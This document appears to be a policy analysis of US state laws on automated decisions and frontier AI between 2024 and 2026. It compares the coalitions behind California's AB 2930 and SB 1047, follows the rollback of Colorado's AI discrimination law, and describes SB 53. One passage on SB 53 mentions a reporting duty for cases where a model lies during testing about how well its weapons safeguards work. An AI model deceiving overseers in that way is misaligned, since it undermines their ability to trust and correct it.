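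The groups worried most about the definition of a covered tool. As introduced, the bill applied only to software developed and marketed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. A vendor could avoid the bill by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer could do so by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. The groups pointed to New York City, whose law on hiring software has a similar limit. Researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had found that few companies there were carrying out the required audits or publishing the results.

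The signatories also wanted independent auditors to do the impact assessments. The bill's test covered only disparate impact, so a company could fail to notice that disabled applicants were unable to use a tool. Under the original wording, an employer could also start using a tool in January 2025 and not assess it until January 2026.

The groups asked Bauer-Kahan to restore individuals' right to sue and to remove the 45-day grace period for companies that broke the rules. California's consumer privacy law once had a similar grace period, and the state brought one enforcement action in the law's first four years.

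The groups did want to limit the bill in one way, by having it cover recruitment and hiring but not the management of existing workers. They argued that workplace software does many kinds of harm besides discrimination, and that unions should help write separate rules for it.

Bauer-Kahan accepted much of this. She replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor", which was weaker than the "contributing factor" the groups had proposed but still covered rubber-stamping. By July, the bill still covered existing workers and required companies to assess new tools before first using them, deal with the risks they found and explain decisions afterwards. The groups did not get independent auditors, the right to sue or an end to the grace period.

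Twelve of the fifteen signatories nevertheless registered full support by July 2. The nurses did not, because they still wanted existing workers left out. SEIU California and Oakland Privacy are also missing from the July list, but Senate staff don't list conditional supporters, so their positions may not have changed.

Microsoft and Workday had dropped off the list by then, so within eleven weeks the bill had lost its corporate supporters and gained civil-rights advocates. The staff did not comment on the companies' departure, but the amendments may explain it, since they brought more software under the bill and expressly barred vendors from releasing discriminatory tools.

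### The opposition, and the end of the bill

Twenty-eight organisations opposed the bill in April. All but one were business associations, including groups for bankers, insurers, estate agents, hoteliers and retailers. They wrote that the bill applied to "every industry imaginable" and was not limited to risky uses. They wanted only the attorney general to enforce the bill, and wanted assessments kept out of public records so that companies could be candid without helping people sue them.

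The bill's opponents also won concessions. Bauer-Kahan exempted the assessments from disclosure under the state's public-records law and raised the threshold for small firms from 25 employees to 55. She also changed the definition of algorithmic discrimination from "unjustified" to "unlawful" differences in treatment, as Google had asked. Google still opposed the bill, saying that the law already banned discrimination by software wherever it banned discrimination by people. Hospitals, banks and insurers each asked for an exemption, arguing that other laws already regulated them.

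The remaining opponent in April was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which thought a single set of standards could not suit so many kinds of decision. By July, ACLU California Action, the lobbying arm of the state's American Civil Liberties Union affiliates, also opposed the bill, and staff did not record why. Civil-rights advocates were therefore divided over their own bill, and an outsider who wanted to help would have had to choose between TechEquity and the ACLU. This makes it harder to blame AI safety groups for staying away.

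The full Assembly passed the bill by 50 votes to 14, a slightly wider margin than SB 1047 would receive there in August. But opposition grew in the Senate. By late August nearly 100 companies opposed the bill, and Microsoft, which had supported it in April, was lobbying against it alongside Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The Senate Appropriations Committee then narrowed the bill to employment. Neither the landlord in the example above nor the vendor of its software would have had any duties left. The committee removed housing, credit and education, which the signatories of the April letter wanted covered, and kept employment, the one field where they had asked for the bill to do less. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill, and it died without a vote on the Senate floor.

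### The two lists of supporters

Two hearings held a fortnight apart allow a reasonably fair comparison, because each bill had by then passed its first house. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 1047 on June 18, 2024, and listed 39 supporters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard AB 2930 on July 2 and listed 13. (The printed list has 12 lines, because two names run together on one of them.)

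| | AB 2930, July 2, 2024 (13 supporters) | SB 1047, June 18, 2024 (39 supporters) |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Economic Security California Action | The same organisation, listed as Economic Security Project Action |
| Unions | American Federation of Musicians, Local 7 | SEIU California |
| Civil-rights, legal, consumer and community groups | TechEquity; Consumer Reports; Legal Aid at Work; Greenlining Institute; Equal Rights Advocates; Center on Race and Digital Justice; Secure Justice; California Employment Lawyers Association; Rise Economy; East Bay Community Law Center; Center for Democracy and Technology | Latino Community Foundation |
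| AI safety groups, research organisations, startups, investors and others | None | 36, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Redwood Research, The Future Society and Chapman University |

Only one organisation supported both SB 1047 and AB 2930. The two committees listed it under different names, so a computer matching the lists would not find it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists earlier supporters of that bill for April 2, including the Future of Life Institute. Adding them does not change the result, nor does adding Microsoft and Workday, which supported AB 2930 in April.

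Economic Security California Action did substantial work on both bills. It signed the detailed letter on AB 2930 and sponsored SB 1047. The group focuses on economic power, which matters as much when a tenant's application is rejected as when a startup needs access to chips.

A few other groups took positions on both SB 1047 and AB 2930. SEIU California supported SB 1047 outright and AB 2930 conditionally. Oakland Privacy conditionally supported both bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 2930 and asked for SB 1047 to be cut back to its public computing cluster. These are labour, privacy and civil-liberties groups, so their positions are not evidence of AI safety groups supporting AB 2930.

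The comparison is good evidence that the main AI safety groups did not formally help AB 2930. Three of them were active in Sacramento that spring and knew how to register a position, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their absence. Encode's absence is the most surprising, because it grew out of the fight against risk scores for defendants. AB 2930 covered some criminal-justice decisions, and the bill's supporters cited evidence that such scores wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white ones.

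But the lists cannot show why these groups stayed away. Encode was sponsoring another bill, and any of the groups may have thought that a letter from an AI safety group would add little to a debate about credit and housing. Groups may also have helped without registering. Consumer Watchdog, a California consumer group, wrote favourably about both bills in a single post in the summer of 2024 but is on neither list. The lists also cannot show whether SB 1047 drew effort away from AB 2930, because the absent groups may never have planned to work on hiring software.

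The difference in the lists' length, 39 supporters for SB 1047 and 13 for AB 2930, means even less, because SB 1047 had three sponsors to collect endorsements and AB 2930 had no outside sponsor. Many of SB 1047's supporters were also small companies and research groups that seldom lobby. The counts therefore don't show that the public, or even advocacy groups, cared three times as much about catastrophes as about discrimination.

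Twelve of AB 2930's thirteen supporters are likewise missing from the SB 1047 lists, including TechEquity, whose chief program officer later praised SB 1047's passage. A simpler reading than rivalry is that most groups lobbied on the subject they knew. Treating a missing name as a sign of rivalry would make civil-rights advocates rivals of SB 1047 to the same degree.

Business associations more often took positions on both subjects. Of the 19 groups that opposed SB 1047 in June, nine also opposed AB 2930 at one of its two hearings, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Eight of the nine did so in April and were no longer listed in July. Even so, the two bills had many more opponents in common than supporters, though they regulated different companies.

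### AB 1018 and SB 420

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, which took up several of the demands in the 2024 letter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 420 (Padilla)* (2025) describes AB 1018 as it stood that April. Both developers and deployers would have to undergo third-party audits. People could opt out of an automated decision, correct wrong information and appeal the result. Public enforcers could seek up to $25,000 per violation.

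TechEquity and SEIU California, which had spent 2024 asking for amendments to Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, sponsored AB 1018. The new bill therefore had outside organisations with a stake in finding other supporters, which AB 2930 had lacked. No AI safety group is among the sponsors. It is unclear from the Senate committee's outline of the bill whether Encode or the Future of Life Institute sent a letter of support, which would matter less than sponsorship.

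Senator Steve Padilla's SB 420 covered much the same ground in the same year but had little support. It required impact assessments for "high-risk" automated decision systems, notice to the people affected, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. At its hearing on April 8, 2025, the only registered supporter was the Church State Council, a religious-liberty group, and three business associations opposed it.

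TechEquity and SEIU wrote to the committee with concerns about SB 420 instead of supporting it. TechEquity objected that the bill covered decisions about "access to" or "approval for" a service, which could leave out changes to a person's insurance rates or the monitoring of a worker's performance. The bill also borrowed exemptions from the European Union's AI Act without the accompanying European rules. SEIU thought the trade-secret exemption and the chance to cure violations would make many of the protections hard to use. No AI safety group registered support for the bill, but neither did the established civil-rights groups, and a group following TechEquity's lead would not have done so. The safety groups' absence is therefore weak evidence that they were indifferent to discrimination.

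### The No Robo Bosses Acts

The 2024 letter had called for separate rules, written with the unions, on software that manages workers. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced such a bill, SB 7, in March 2025. It would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using an automated decision system, and to let them correct its data and appeal its decisions. The bill covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

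The legislature passed SB 7 in September, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, Newsom shared McNerney's concern about unregulated decisions but objected that the notice rules would reach businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* adds that he thought the bill duplicated existing regulation. Businesses had raised similar objections to AB 2930. Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were largely different and concerned the size of models.

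McNerney's second version, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, was narrower. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker (deactivation is how a gig-work app dismisses a driver). If the system was the main evaluator, a person has to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Workers have a right to know that an employer used AI to discipline or fire them, and they can ask for the data behind the decision.

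Under the law, a delivery driver locked out of her app because software flagged her for fraud could find out that software was responsible, ask for the records and insist on a person having checked them. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it. An earlier version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), also barred employers from using such systems to infer a worker's protected status.

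The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. In *SB 947*, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a large coalition of unions and advocacy groups behind it and named two members, the California Nurses Association and TechEquity Action. An AI safety group may have joined the coalition, but none was prominent enough for the staff to mention. The federation had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024. On the public record, California's unions have supported AI safety advocates' bills more than those advocates have supported the unions' bills.

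The California Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate gave final approval by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, along with other workplace AI bills that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, treated the day as a success for the unions. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, called the law the country's first ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

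The new law protects people who already have a job. It does not require anyone to test software for bias before using it, and it does not protect the rejected rental and loan applicants whom AB 2930 was meant to help.

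## Colorado's AI discrimination law and similar bills in other states

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the kind of law that California's legislature could not agree on. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, dropping most of it before it took effect. The new law requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but no longer requires them to look for discrimination. Civil-rights, labour, disability and consumer groups became the 2024 law's main defenders, although the state's unions opposed it at first. The AI safety groups that were very active in Sacramento do not appear on either side in Colorado's lobbying lists from those years.

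### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 dealt with "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so a company could be responsible for software that unintentionally disadvantaged one group (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024).

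Under the reasonable care standard, a company would not have broken the law just because its software turned out to be biased, provided it had taken sensible steps to find and prevent the bias. The law listed such steps, and a company that followed them gained a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the company had been careful unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

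Suppose a private college used software to choose among applicants. The supplier would have to give the college a description of the system and the documents needed for an impact assessment. It would also have to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If the supplier learned that the software had probably discriminated against someone, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

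The college had more duties. It had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and check every year that the software was not discriminating. It also had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct errors in their personal data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person if technically feasible. If the college discovered discrimination, it too had 90 days to report it.

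Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, and he could also write more detailed rules. A company had a further defence if it complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk and took specified measures to find and fix its violations. Insurers and banks that followed certain other rules counted as compliant. A separate provision required nearly any business with a chatbot to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system.

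Colorado's law, like California's AB 2930, relied on companies to test their own tools and gave individuals no right to sue. AB 2930 also expressly barred vendors from selling a tool that failed the test, which Colorado's law did not do.

### The unions' opposition in 2024

The bill came from a multistate group of legislators who began meeting in the summer of 2023, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in the Colorado Senate, introduced it on April 10, 2024, and it passed four weeks later.

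Few advocates were enthusiastic about Colorado's bill. The state's lobbyists register whether each client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. FastDemocracy's copy of that register, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists more than 80 organisations, and only Consumer Reports registered support. The ACLU of Colorado, Google and Microsoft wanted amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, and a Teamsters local registered opposition two days after the bill appeared. AFT Colorado, a teachers' union, did the same the next day.

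At a House hearing on May 4, the AFL-CIO and a representative of the Alphabet Workers Union testified against SB24-205 on the same panel as the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records one witness in support, from a firm called January's Advisory Group, but does not record the unions' reasons. By the time the bill passed on May 8, the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters local and AFT Colorado had changed their registrations to "amending" or "monitoring".

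In December 2024 all three unions signed a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), that called the new law "a welcome step" and asked legislators to strengthen it. This suggests that the unions had found the bill too weak. The letter's other ten signatories included the ACLU of Colorado, the American Association of People with Disabilities, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and TechEquity's advocacy arm.

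The letter's signatories asked Colorado to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the impact assessments, the notices and the appeals. They also asked for an outright ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, and for assessments that tested whether a tool worked at all. They wanted to remove the presumptions and defences they thought would let companies escape responsibility, and to let consumers and local district attorneys sue. Several of these demands match what California's advocates had asked for in AB 2930 that spring.

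No AI safety group appears on the 2024 lobbying register or among the witnesses at the House hearing. The register is better evidence that these groups were not involved than a California list of letters would be, because it also includes organisations that are only monitoring legislation. Frontier Airlines, DoorDash and a landscapers' association all had lobbyists registered on the bill. But the register would not include a group that had only written to a legislator.

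Encode's Sunny Gandhi testified for SB 1047 in Sacramento on April 23, and the Colorado Senate's judiciary committee approved SB 24-205 the following day. Encode was a small organisation sponsoring the country's most contested frontier bill, and it might well not have noticed a four-week campaign in Denver. Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the next two years, when the Colorado law's future was regularly in the national news.

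### Two failed attempts at repair

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024. He asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before they took effect in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He worried most about a "complex compliance regime" for companies. A task force met in public to work out the changes but could not agree on them.

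Rodriguez tried to amend the law in the last days of the 2025 session, with SB 25-318. Technology companies and the Denver chamber testified against it, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) shows that Rodriguez moved to kill his own bill on May 5, a week after introducing it. He had lost support on both sides. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows that the association of lawyers who represent employees in disputes with their employers and the Colorado Technology Association had both registered against the bill. EPIC and Consumer Reports were only monitoring it, and AI safety groups were again absent.

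Polis then called a special session for August, partly to deal with the AI law. Rodriguez and his allies introduced the AI Sunshine Act, SB 25B-004, which was already weaker than the 2024 law. EPIC (2025) described it as paring that law down to "the most important individual rights", beginning with the right to know when a company uses an algorithm to make a consequential decision. The bill also let people see and correct the data behind a decision. The ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* does not list impact assessments among the protections.

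In exchange, the advocates would have gained a rule that the 2024 law lacked. If an automated system led to a violation of existing law, its developer would have shared responsibility with the deployer, unless the developer could show that the deployer had misused the system. Someone turned away by a small landlord could then have tried to hold the software company responsible too. The rule would also have given software companies a reason to find bias before their customers did, even without a legal duty to write an assessment.

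More than 50 local and national organisations supported the Sunshine Act, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* (2025). They included the ACLU of Colorado, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, AARP Colorado and the National Employment Law Project. At the Senate hearing on August 21, 26 witnesses spoke for the bill, three against it, and 14 asked for amendments. The supporters listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) included the National Multiple Sclerosis Society, the communications workers' union and the AFL-CIO, which had registered against the original law sixteen months earlier.

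The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Secure AI Project did not testify. Distance does not explain their absence, since TechEquity came from California to testify and the research institute Data & Society came from New York. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), an early list of lobbying registrations, includes no AI safety groups either. One or more of these groups may have joined the coalition of 50, since Government Technology names only five of its members, but none played a visible part.

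The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025), a trade group, called the draft unworkable and asked for a delay until at least 2027. The committee approved the bill 4 to 3. Four days later the Senate passed it with almost all of its provisions removed. According to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), SB 25B-004 as enacted only moved the 2024 law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

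A list of the bill's supporters would be misleading, because it would show the ACLU and the computer industry in agreement when they had supported nearly opposite texts under the same bill number. The coalition had endorsed a bill on transparency and shared responsibility, and it objected that further delay would leave Coloradans unprotected and reward "intransigence" by corporate negotiators. Another trade group, CCIA (2025), wrote to Polis in support of the bill after it had become a bill to delay the law.

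### The lawsuit, and why it did not write the new law

Polis had convened a second working group, which met in private. Its members included unions, consumer groups and business associations. They went through 11 drafts in six months, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026), and agreed unanimously on one in March 2026.

On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado enforcing the 2024 law. The US Department of Justice filed its own complaint on April 24, in line with a White House order to challenge state AI laws. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), the department argued that the required disclosures were compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, and that the rules against discrimination made companies take account of race and sex in ways the Constitution forbids. It also called the compliance rules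 unduly burdensome.

The complaint about race and sex concerns a central part of an impact assessment. A company has to compare the two groups to find out whether its software rejects more women than men, and it may have to change the software because of what it finds. Civil-rights advocates regard this as the ordinary way to prevent discrimination, but the Justice Department regarded the resulting duty as itself a form of discrimination.

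On April 27 a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement in which Colorado's attorney general promised xAI not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on the company's request for a preliminary injunction. No judge ruled on the merits of the case. Law firms disagreed about the timetable. McDermott understood that xAI would file its request after the state adopted rules under the old law or its successor, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave June 11 as the deadline.

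Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, soon after the lawsuit. With one exception, the bill was virtually identical to the working group's draft, according to the Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. The group had published that draft in March, before xAI sued. The main concessions came from two years of pressure from business and the governor, rather than from xAI and the Justice Department, though the suit may have hurried legislators and it gave the law's defenders a reason to settle.

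The case may still matter to AI safety advocates. Frontier laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require developers to disclose information. If a court held that Colorado's disclosures were unconstitutional compelled speech, companies could try the same argument against a frontier law.

### What the replacement dropped and kept

The Senate passed the replacement bill, SB 26-189, by 34 votes to 1, and the House passed it by 57 to 6. The House had approved the original by only 41 to 22 in 2024. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

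| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | On developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments, risk-management programmes, annual reviews | On deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Notice that a chatbot or similar system is AI | For any system that interacts with consumers | Dropped |
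| Documentation for deployers | Included information for impact assessments | Kept, without the details on testing and discrimination risks |
| Notice of an automated decision | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, data sources and the system's contribution | Plain-language account of the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept |
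| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days' notice until 2030 |

Discrimination by software is still illegal under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law. The replacement, SB 26-189, sets out how courts divide fault when someone sues under that law. The developer and deployer are each liable for their own share, and a developer is generally not liable if the customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended or documented. This gives victims much less than the Sunshine Act offered. McDermott notes that the new law prohibits joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from either party.

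Some provisions are stronger or clearer than they appear in the table. The person who reviews a decision must have the training and authority to overturn it and may not simply defer to the software. Notices must be accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. The 60-day grace period does not protect a company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly. Worse prices or terms can count as an adverse outcome if they are bad enough to limit access to something like a loan.

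The law also has large exemptions. Health care is one of its listed subjects, but most health-care providers and their contractors are exempt from nearly all of the duties because federal privacy law already covers them. Insurers that follow Colorado's own rules on algorithms count as compliant. EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the industries most likely to automate important decisions were exempt.

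Colorado lost impact assessments when it replaced its 2024 AI law. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, who helped write the new law, said that he had once applied for a job and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job "as James, not Rashad" and got it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Coleman found the bias because he applied twice and could compare the results, and an impact assessment makes that comparison across thousands of applicants.

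Under the 2026 law, an applicant named Rashad would learn that software had helped to reject him. He could check his data for errors, but there might be none, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law does not require a company to correct the software's scores or predictions. He could also ask for a human reviewer, who would have only his file to look at. If the software treated people with names like his worse, neither he nor the reviewer would necessarily notice, and nobody would have a duty under this law to check. The notice might make him suspicious enough to sue under the older law, but he would have to find the evidence himself.

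### How the defenders judged it

Nobody spoke against SB 26-189 at its first hearing, on May 5. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado called it "an important step" towards helping people understand how automated systems shape decisions about them. Advocates for low-income and disabled people said the new framework was more workable than the old one, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). The president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also testified in support.

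Other defenders of the 2024 law were less happy with the bill. Robert Lindgren of the AFL-CIO said that workers would have fewer protections without the risk analyses and impact assessments, The Sum & Substance reported. The AFL-CIO and the communications workers wanted to remove the grace period. Serena Oduro of Data & Society wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems and report the results every year. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, expected more complaints than the attorney general's office could handle and asked for a right to sue. After the bill passed, EPIC said the bill had removed "important safety and testing requirements".

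The groups disagreed about how good the bill was, but none sought to defeat it. Unions and consumer groups had approved the working group's draft, which limited how hard they could attack a bill based on it. They may also have feared a worse outcome if it failed, because the 2024 law was weeks from taking effect, the attorney general had agreed not to enforce it, and the governor, who would have to sign any stronger bill, had wanted a weaker one for two years. Rodriguez told colleagues that he was "not happy" with the result, "but it's a start".

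Published accounts of the hearing do not mention the Center for Democracy and Technology or the National Employment Law Project, two of the Sunshine Act's national supporters. They also do not mention any AI safety groups, which seem not to have publicly explained why they stayed away from Colorado. The most likely reason, as with AB 2930, is that they saw hiring, housing and credit as issues for other groups.

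Help from AI safety groups would not necessarily have saved the law. More than 50 organisations supported it in August 2025, and a few more witnesses would not have changed Governor Polis's mind or matched the resources of the companies opposing it. The law's defenders lacked a governor willing to sign what they wanted. AI safety groups might have had some influence on him if they could have presented the law as part of a wider system of AI testing, but nobody tried this.

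### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Similar bills in Virginia and Connecticut did not become law. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in early 2025, with duties of reasonable care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, saying it would hold back jobs and innovation. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, got SB 2 through the state Senate in 2024 and a milder version in 2025. The House did not vote on either version because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed them.

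Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, wrote the Texas bill, HB 1709, which combined impact assessments for high-risk systems with bans on certain uses of AI. After strong criticism, he replaced it in 2025 with HB 149, which became law that summer. HB 149 forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results are not enough to prove intent. The law would therefore do little about software like Amazon's experimental hiring tool, whose bias nobody had intended.

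Governors of both parties stopped or weakened these laws, usually citing business concerns. Civil-rights advocates complained that such bills did too little. They had objected even to Colorado's law, the strongest, because of its exemptions, its defences and the lack of a right to sue. Sponsors could seldom satisfy one side without losing the other, as Rodriguez discovered with SB 25-318.

### The objection from writers worried about catastrophe

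Some people who wanted strict rules for frontier models disliked these bills. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who had supported SB 1047, opposed the Texas bill. These critics argue that such laws are costly and badly targeted. SB 1047 would have applied to a few wealthy developers, while a law on consequential decisions requires schools, clinics, landlords and employers, many of them small, to document tools that are mostly harmless. The critics expect some of these organizations to avoid AI altogether, even where it would make better decisions than a tired person. They also argue that the documentation does nothing to stop someone from building a model that can help make a biological weapon.

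A person can consistently support tests for frontier models but not for rental software, because testing is much easier to justify when the possible harm is thousands of deaths and only a few firms must pay for it. Critics also had some evidence on costs from Colorado. Business leaders blamed the 2024 law for the software company Palantir's departure from the state, and Republican senator Lisa Frizell said, in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026), that it had signalled that Colorado was "not open for business".

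The law's defenders answered that the harm was already happening and that its victims mostly could not see it. The ACLU of Colorado argued that people lose jobs, apartments and medical care because of wrong or biased data, and often never learn that software was involved. Representative Manny Rutinel said of the Sunshine Act that it "doesn't ban AI, it prevents secrecy". That is a good reply to objections about notices and explanations, which cost little, but a less complete one about impact assessments, which cost more. By August 2025, the defenders were willing to give up those assessments in exchange for shared liability.

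The weaker half of the objection is that the civil-rights law is badly aimed. A law against biased lending can't be faulted for failing to prevent bioterrorism, any more than a frontier law can be faulted for failing to prevent biased lending. The difference in aim would matter if the two kinds of law had to compete for the same votes or the same tolerance for regulation. That would be the reverse of the diversion claim, with the civil-rights bill crowding out the frontier bill.

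Colorado's law could have tested the complaint about cost, but the state postponed it and then repealed it six weeks before the new starting date, so no company ever had to complete an assessment under it. Palantir and the others were reacting to a law they expected to take effect. Nobody knows what the assessments would have cost a small employer, or how much discrimination they would have revealed.

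## The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, 2025 and 2026

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, three states passed frontier laws that require less of developers. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Child-safety groups joined the campaigns for these laws, as did some of the companies the laws would bind. Only some civil-rights advocates joined. The organisations behind California's bills on automated decisions endorsed SB 53, but the large national civil-rights groups again did not endorse the bill.

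### SB 53 and its sponsors

Newsom's working group on frontier models published its final report in June 2025. The group wanted developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, and wanted the law to protect employees who speak up. It called this approach "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

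Wiener said startup founders and AI engineers in San Francisco had brought the subject to him. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he named algorithmic discrimination first among the risks that other bills addressed, and said SB 53 was "never intended to cover the field". He had designed SB 1047 to be narrow too, but he now said openly that discrimination was a real problem for another legislator's bill to address.

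The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists duties for large developers. They must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use internally. Companies that train a frontier model but earn less than $500 million a year must report incidents too, but when they release a model they need to publish only basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses.

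Some of the duties are highly specialised. For example, SB 53 requires a company to report when it catches its model lying, during routine testing, about how well its safeguards against weapons requests are working, if the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* called this requirement a world first. SB 53 would require nothing of the company if the same model advised an employer to turn down every applicant over fifty.

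The law also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, if legislators fund it. Fourteen people will plan the cluster. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three of them from labour organisations, and a Senate committee appoints three from groups that may include ethicists and consumer advocates. This gives unions and consumer groups some influence over public computing, but none over how companies test their models.

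### The cuts of September 2025

Legislators weakened the bill in its last weeks in response to opponents. They dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year.

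*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The amendments also removed requirements to report the theft of code, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Under the final definition, a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

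The cuts to audits and to whistleblower protection for contractors make each other worse. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in Transformer, pointed out that without audits, enforcement depends on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers. Companies often hire outside contractors to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour, and these contractors are well placed to notice when a company ignores its published framework. SB 53 does not protect them if they tell the attorney general, because it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

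Civil-rights advocates had no direct stake in most of these provisions, but they had wanted similar ones in their own bills. The groups that negotiated over AB 2930 in 2024 asked for a requirement to use independent auditors and did not get it. AI safety advocates also failed to get this requirement a year later. The ban on local rules did civil-rights advocates little harm, because it concerned frontier models and left cities free to regulate software used in hiring or renting.

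### Who registered support for SB 53

The committee's list of supporters for the hearing on September 11, 2025 has 56 entries, or 54 organisations if the three Encode entries are counted as one. Many had been involved in the SB 1047 campaign, including Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and several startups. The newer supporters included privacy groups and about a dozen children's and youth organisations, such as Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego.

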